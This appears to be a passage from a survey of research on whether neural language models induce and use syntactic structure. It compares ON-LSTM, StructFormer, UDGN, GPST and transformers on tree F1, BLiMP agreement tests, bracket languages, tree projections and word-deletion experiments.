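Shen, Tan and colleagues tested grammatical behaviour with a set of sentence pairs designed by Marvin and Linzen. The test works like BLiMP, so guessing would score 50%. Shen, Tan and colleagues trained an ON-LSTM and an ordinary LSTM, each with two layers of 650 units, on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the results for subject-verb agreement, with an invented example of each construction.

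| Construction | Example | ON-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short distance** | | | |
| Simple sentence | *the cats sleep* | 99 | 100 |
| Inside a reported clause | *the dog knows the cats sleep* | 95 | 98 |
| Two short verb phrases | *the cats purr and sleep* | 89 | 92 |
| Inside an object relative clause | *the dog that the cats like barks* (testing *like*) | 84 | 88 |
| The same without *that* | *the dog the cats like barks* (testing *like*) | 78 | 81 |
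| **Long distance** | | | |
| Two long verb phrases | *the cats sit on the mat and sleep* | 74 | 74 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *the cats on the mat sleep* | 67 | 68 |
| Across a subject relative clause | *the cats that like the dog sleep* | 66 | 60 |
| Across an object relative clause | *the cats that the dog likes sleep* | 57 | 52 |
| The same without *that* | *the cats the dog likes sleep* | 54 | 51 |

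ON-LSTM trails on all five short-distance constructions, by an average of 2.8 points. It leads on three of the long-distance ones, where the average difference is 2.6 points in its favour. In all three, a clause separates the subject from the verb, so a record of unfinished constituents should help most, but ON-LSTM still gets only 54% to 66% of these cases right. Shen, Tan and colleagues suggest that the hidden state has too few units to store both long-range and short-range information.

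The results for reflexive pronouns such as *themselves* don't fit that explanation. ON-LSTM beats the LSTM at short distance (89% against 82%, and 86% against 80% in a reported clause), but the two are almost level across a relative clause (57% and 58%). Results are even more erratic for words such as *ever*, which normally need an earlier negative such as *no*. In simple sentences, ON-LSTM ranked the grammatical version above the ungrammatical one only 7% of the time, compared with 63% for the LSTM. A score this far below chance suggests that some misleading cue outweighed the grammar. Shen, Tan and colleagues found that these results varied unusually widely with the training settings, and suggest non-syntactic cues in the test as a possible cause.

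We can learn little about F1 from these figures. The two networks are smaller than the ON-LSTM whose trees scored 47.7 and were trained on different text, and Shen, Tan and colleagues did not score the trees of either network. Dyer and colleagues obtained an F1 of 47.0 from an ordinary LSTM's forget gates, so the two designs may not differ much in tree quality.

ON-LSTM had a clearer advantage at classifying the logical relation between two expressions in an artificial language with six words and the operations *and*, *or* and *not*. Both models learned from expressions with up to six operations, and ON-LSTM's lead grew as the test expressions got longer than that. An expression's meaning in this language depends entirely on how its parts are nested, which is seldom true of the agreement tests.

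### Three newer structure-inducing models

Arps and colleagues evaluated both trees and grammatical behaviour in three newer language models that form a structure while learning from text:

- StructFormer derives links between words from its split scores and uses them to limit the transformer's attention.
- UDGN, short for Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network, also limits attention with links between words, but an LSTM that reads in both directions proposes them.
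- GPST, short for Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer, forms a binary constituency tree. One part builds vectors for spans, and another uses them while generating the words and the steps that combine them into phrases.

StructFormer, UDGN and GPST therefore all use their induced structure by design. StructFormer and UDGN learned by filling in hidden words, while GPST also learned to predict text from left to right. Arps and colleagues trained each design three times on about 100 million tokens of English, with about 15 million parameters per model. They used an ordinary transformer encoder as the baseline.

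They also trained small models on artificial languages of nested brackets. In a string such as ( [ ] ), each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening one, so the correct structure is known and unambiguous. Three of the languages had 1, 2 and 64 types of bracket. A fourth had two types plus an unspecified bracket that can pair with either, just as *fish* can be singular or plural. Training strings had up to 96 tokens, and some test strings had up to 192.

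#### Consistency and match with reference structures

None of the designs produced the same English structures in every run. Within a run, the structures changed most in the first 20,000 training steps. They never settled completely, but after 50,000 steps, those from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart agreed at 87% or more. So a single run keeps roughly the structures it develops early on.

The English links from StructFormer and UDGN also matched a parser's poorly. StructFormer linked 14% to 26% of words to the head the parser chose, and UDGN about 20%. Arps and colleagues conclude that neither model's trees resemble a trivial tree, because neither model always links a word to the previous word or always to the next. But if we add the two options together, StructFormer linked 80% to 86% of words to an immediate neighbour, and UDGN 61% to 68%. GPST matched parser trees better, with an F1 of 41.1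 in its third run.

On the bracket languages, GPST's trees agreed well across runs, even for strings longer than any in training. With 64 bracket types, they contained about 88% of the correct constituents. UDGN found 70% to 84% of the correct links in that language, but StructFormer found only 5% to 8%. StructFormer often assigned most of the probability to linking a bracket to itself. The program then deletes that option without rescaling the rest, so the other brackets are left with very small, nearly equal probabilities.

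#### Grammatical behaviour

For English, Arps and colleagues used BLiMP and tested the best model of each design, chosen by perplexity. These are some of the accuracies:

| Test | Transformer | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 76.3 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 85.6 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Agreement past a noun (*the owner of the cats sleeps*) | 86.4 | 79.4 | 64.6 | 88.8 |
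| Agreement past a relative clause (*the owner that likes the cats sleeps*) | 67.0 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| Reflexives and what they can refer to | 71.1 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Determiner and noun (*these cats*) | 93.8 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Questions with a gap (*what did the cat see?*) | 75.1 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Phrases that a question word can't leave | 60.2 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| Omitted nouns | 80.7 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 59.2 |

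The ordinary transformer, which has no tree component, did best overall. Of the other three models, GPST had the most parser-like structures but scored below StructFormer. Its strengths suggest that these structures may help with nesting. Among the tests of subject–verb agreement, GPST had its largest lead over the transformer, 6.7 points, where a relative clause with a misleading noun separates the subject from its verb. But it was at chance on phrases that a question word can't move out of, and this restriction also depends on nesting.

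On the bracket languages, the models had to tell a correct string from one with a swapped or replaced bracket. All scored close to 100% accuracy on strings of lengths seen in training. On longer strings with unspecified brackets, all three structure-inducing designs beat the ordinary transformer, the reverse of the English result. GPST did best and lost the least accuracy when the two brackets were far apart. StructFormer was slightly ahead of the transformer.

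The results probably differ because matching the brackets is all there is to learn in these languages. In English, a transformer can do well on many BLiMP items by learning about particular words and short sequences, and restricting its attention may interfere with this learning. English sentences are also ambiguous, so their structure is harder to infer from text.

The bracket results also include the most direct comparison of tree quality with grammatical behaviour. In the language with unspecified brackets, one run of UDGN found 78% of the correct links on strings of familiar length and another found 48%, but runs of the same design never differed by more than 3 points in grammatical accuracy. With only one type of bracket, UDGN's links always led to the marker at the start or end of the string, and only 7.6% were correct, yet its grammatical accuracy on familiar lengths was close to 100%.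 This isn't surprising, because counting open brackets is enough for that language.

No such comparison exists for English, because Arps and colleagues tested only one run of each design on BLiMP. The designs also differ in their training task and in the kind of structure they form, so comparing three of them can't establish a relationship in either direction. Testing many separately trained copies of GPST on BLiMP would be a much better test, because GPST's trees differ from run to run.

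### Trees from ordinary transformers

The F1 scores that Kim, Choi and colleagues reported for BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet measure only how well a tree can be recovered from each model. These models have no tree component, and the experiment did not test whether changing their attention patterns would change their output. Some of GPT-2's F1 may also come from a branching bias that arises because it attends to earlier words.

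Attention can also pick out a phrase for a reason unrelated to its structure. XLNet's trees contained 68% of adverb phrases, compared with 31% for ON-LSTM. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that words such as *ago*, *too* and *far* have attention patterns unlike their neighbours'. This difference can help the tree-building program find short phrases like *two years ago*, even if the model doesn't treat them as units.

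#### Tree projections

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, came closer to testing use. They started from networks that build a sentence's vector by following a tree, combining small phrases into larger ones. In such a network, the vector for *the mat* depends only on *the* and *mat*, whatever the rest of the sentence is. Their method looks for the tree that makes an ordinary transformer look most like this:

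1. Process the whole sentence and combine the final vectors of the words in a span into one vector, v.
2. Process it again, but above a chosen layer, stop the words in the span from attending to words outside it. Combine their vectors into ṽ.
3. Calculate the distance between the two vectors, 1 − cos(v, ṽ). A small distance means that the rest of the sentence has little effect on the span.
4. Repeat this for every span, and look for the binary tree whose constituents have the smallest total distance.

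The tree score is how far this total falls below the average for random trees. Murty and colleagues prove that the total is also an upper limit on the error of the best tree-following imitation of the transformer. So if the total is small, some tree-following network could closely reproduce the transformer's vectors.

They trained eight small transformers on three tasks. In COGS, the model translates artificial English sentences into logical formulas. In GeoQuery, it turns questions about US geography into database queries. In M-PCFGSET, it carries out nested instructions for editing lists. The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight encoders. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the F1 of the trees also rose.

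Murty and colleagues also trained a decoder to produce the correct trees from the encoders' vectors. The decoder's F1 levelled off after about 4,000 steps of encoder training on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET, while the F1 of the projected trees kept rising. A supervised decoder could therefore recover trees from the encoder's vectors well before the encoder's own computation followed them.

To check that the trees reflected the computation, Murty and colleagues added a little noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight models, the noise had a larger effect on words in the same constituent than on equally distant words outside it. Constituents from random trees showed no such difference. Because this is an intervention, it shows that information in these networks flows more within the induced constituents, but it doesn't show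 that the final answers depend on that pattern.

The evidence linking trees to correct answers is correlational. Murty and colleagues tested checkpoints from five runs of a four-layer model on new combinations of familiar words. On COGS and GeoQuery, both the tree score and F1 predicted accuracy on these combinations better than accuracy on ordinary test items did. On M-PCFGSET, ordinary accuracy predicted it perfectly. A higher F1 therefore goes with better generalisation in these tests. But later checkpoints tend to be better at everything, and on COGS all these measures rise over time, so the trees may not be the cause. Murty and colleagues also used F1, which requires reference trees, to choose the layer at which to block attention.

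The result may not extend to language modelling either. When Murty and colleagues trained encoders on COGS and GeoQuery to fill in hidden words instead, F1 didn't improve in any of the encoders. The datasets were small, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that setting. Working out a sentence's meaning may encourage tree-like computation more than predicting its words does.

### The word-deletion experiments

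Large language models can be tested through their behaviour, without access to their internal values. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people and ChatGPT saw one example of a shortened sentence and tended to delete whole constituents from a new one. One version of the task used examples made by deleting randomly chosen constituents. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results to ChatGPT. A small LSTM trained only on this task did no better than chance after one example, and in Chinese it remained below the human rate even after 700.

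People and ChatGPT also tended to delete different constituents in English and Chinese. Suppose the example deletes *an idea* from *she had an idea*, and the new sentence ends with *planned for the future*. *The future* is a noun phrase, like *an idea*, but *for the future* is in the same place in the tree as *an idea*, directly inside the verb phrase. In English, both people and ChatGPT more often deleted the phrase in the same place, and in Chinese they more often deleted the same kind of phrase. Native Chinese speakers followed the English pattern when they did the task in English.

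Liu and colleagues then paired each test sentence with many examples. Different examples led to different deletions, and they reconstructed a tree from the strings that people or models deleted. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), the reconstruction succeeded for both people and models. The study had 372 human participants.

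This is better evidence of use than a tree derived from attention patterns, because the constituents affect the model's behavior in an unfamiliar task. How far it extends to ordinary language use is disputed. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the task requires people to reason about language, so they could be applying grammar learned at school. The same referee noted that different wordings of the instructions changed ChatGPT's answers substantially, but not people's. Other referees pointed out that ChatGPT's training data might include annotated sentences, and that it can write Penn Treebank-style brackets without any examples.

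A reader of Language Log also objected that picking out one coherent chunk is not the same as representing a whole nested tree. A phrase like *the dog of his uncle* also forms a unit of meaning, and its words often occur together. The preference for phrases in the same place in the tree partly answers the objection, since it involves both a phrase and the larger phrase that contains it, though that is only two levels. The reconstructed trees have more levels, but they combine answers from many separate trials, and no single trial requires the model to represent the whole tree.

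Language models have failed other behavioural tests. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* concerns questions and relative clauses in which a word such as *who* is far from the position where it is interpreted. People process these more easily when there is a clause boundary between the two positions than when the intervening material is a noun phrase. None of the three left-to-right language models tested reproduced this effect. The study covers only these constructions in English, but it shows that a preference for whole constituents in one task doesn't guarantee human-like use of structure in another.

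### Removing syntactic information

The most direct way to test whether a model uses syntactic structure is to remove that structure and see what else gets worse. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* describes such an experiment with supertags, the detailed word labels that Zhang and Bowman also used. When the experimenters erased the information in the models' internal values that helps predict supertags, the models became much worse at predicting words. The drop was similar whether a model had been trained on supertags or only to predict words. So a plain language model evidently learns this information and relies on it.

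The experiment is limited as evidence about trees because a supertag belongs to a single word and also reveals its part of speech, so erasing supertags removes much simpler information too. Part of the drop could occur because the model can no longer distinguish nouns from verbs. Training on supertags also did not make the models' mistakes more human-like on the contrasts most closely tied to syntactic structure.

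Another option is to remove the information from the training text. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*, language models learned worse representations of verbs when the text lacked syntactic information than when it lacked information about which words occur together. This suggests they use syntax to learn what verbs mean. Neither experiment used induced trees. Nobody appears to have applied the same kind of erasure to the split scores of PRPN or ON-LSTM and then measured both F1 and grammatical behaviour.

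### What a low F1 leaves open

Momen (2024), in *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models*, writes that scores in this field are often too low to prove that models follow the linguistic theories behind the reference trees. Low scores don't prove that models fail to follow them either, since a low F1 has several possible causes besides a lack of syntax.

One possible explanation for a low tree score is that the structure is in a different part of the network from the one examined. ON-LSTM's first layer has an F1 of 20.0 and its second has 47.7, so someone who examined only the first layer would have concluded that the model had learned no syntax.

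The information may also be in the right place but in a form that the chosen calculation misses. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this by keeping XLNet's weights fixed and training a single linear layer on treebank trees to calculate split scores from the network's hidden states.

| Network and readout | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, simple distance between attention patterns | 20.1 | 25 | 14 |
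| XLNet, simple distance between attention patterns | 40.1 | 56 | 26 |
| Random weights, trained linear layer | 41.2 | 58 | 29 |
| XLNet, trained linear layer (best of its layers) | 65.1 | 82 | 67 |

The linear layer raises XLNet's F1 by 25 points, but much of that gain comes from what the layer learns from the treebank, because it also raises the score of a network with random weights by 21. On verb phrases, however, the layer widens XLNet's lead over the random network from 12 points, with the simple distance between attention patterns, to 38. XLNet's hidden states therefore contain a lot of information about verb phrases that the simple distance barely captures.

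Finally, the network's computation may fit a different theory of grammar from the treebank's. Murty and colleagues criticise methods that require reference trees because they can't recognise a network whose computation follows some other kind of tree. The supertags in the erasure experiment come from combinatory categorial grammar, which allows a subject and verb to combine before the object is added. In that theory, ((((the cat) sat) on) (the mat)) is a legitimate way to build the sentence and gives the same meaning as the usual tree, but its F1 against the treebank's tree is only 50. Similarly, a network could represent every link of a dependency tree correctly and still have no quantity that rises and falls with the height of a constituency tree.

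Researchers can test whether each of these possibilities explains a low score. They can try other layers, compare a trained readout with the same readout on random weights, or score the network against another formalism. If the network fails all of these tests and also gets agreement wrong across a relative clause, the simplest explanation is that it hasn't learned the structure.
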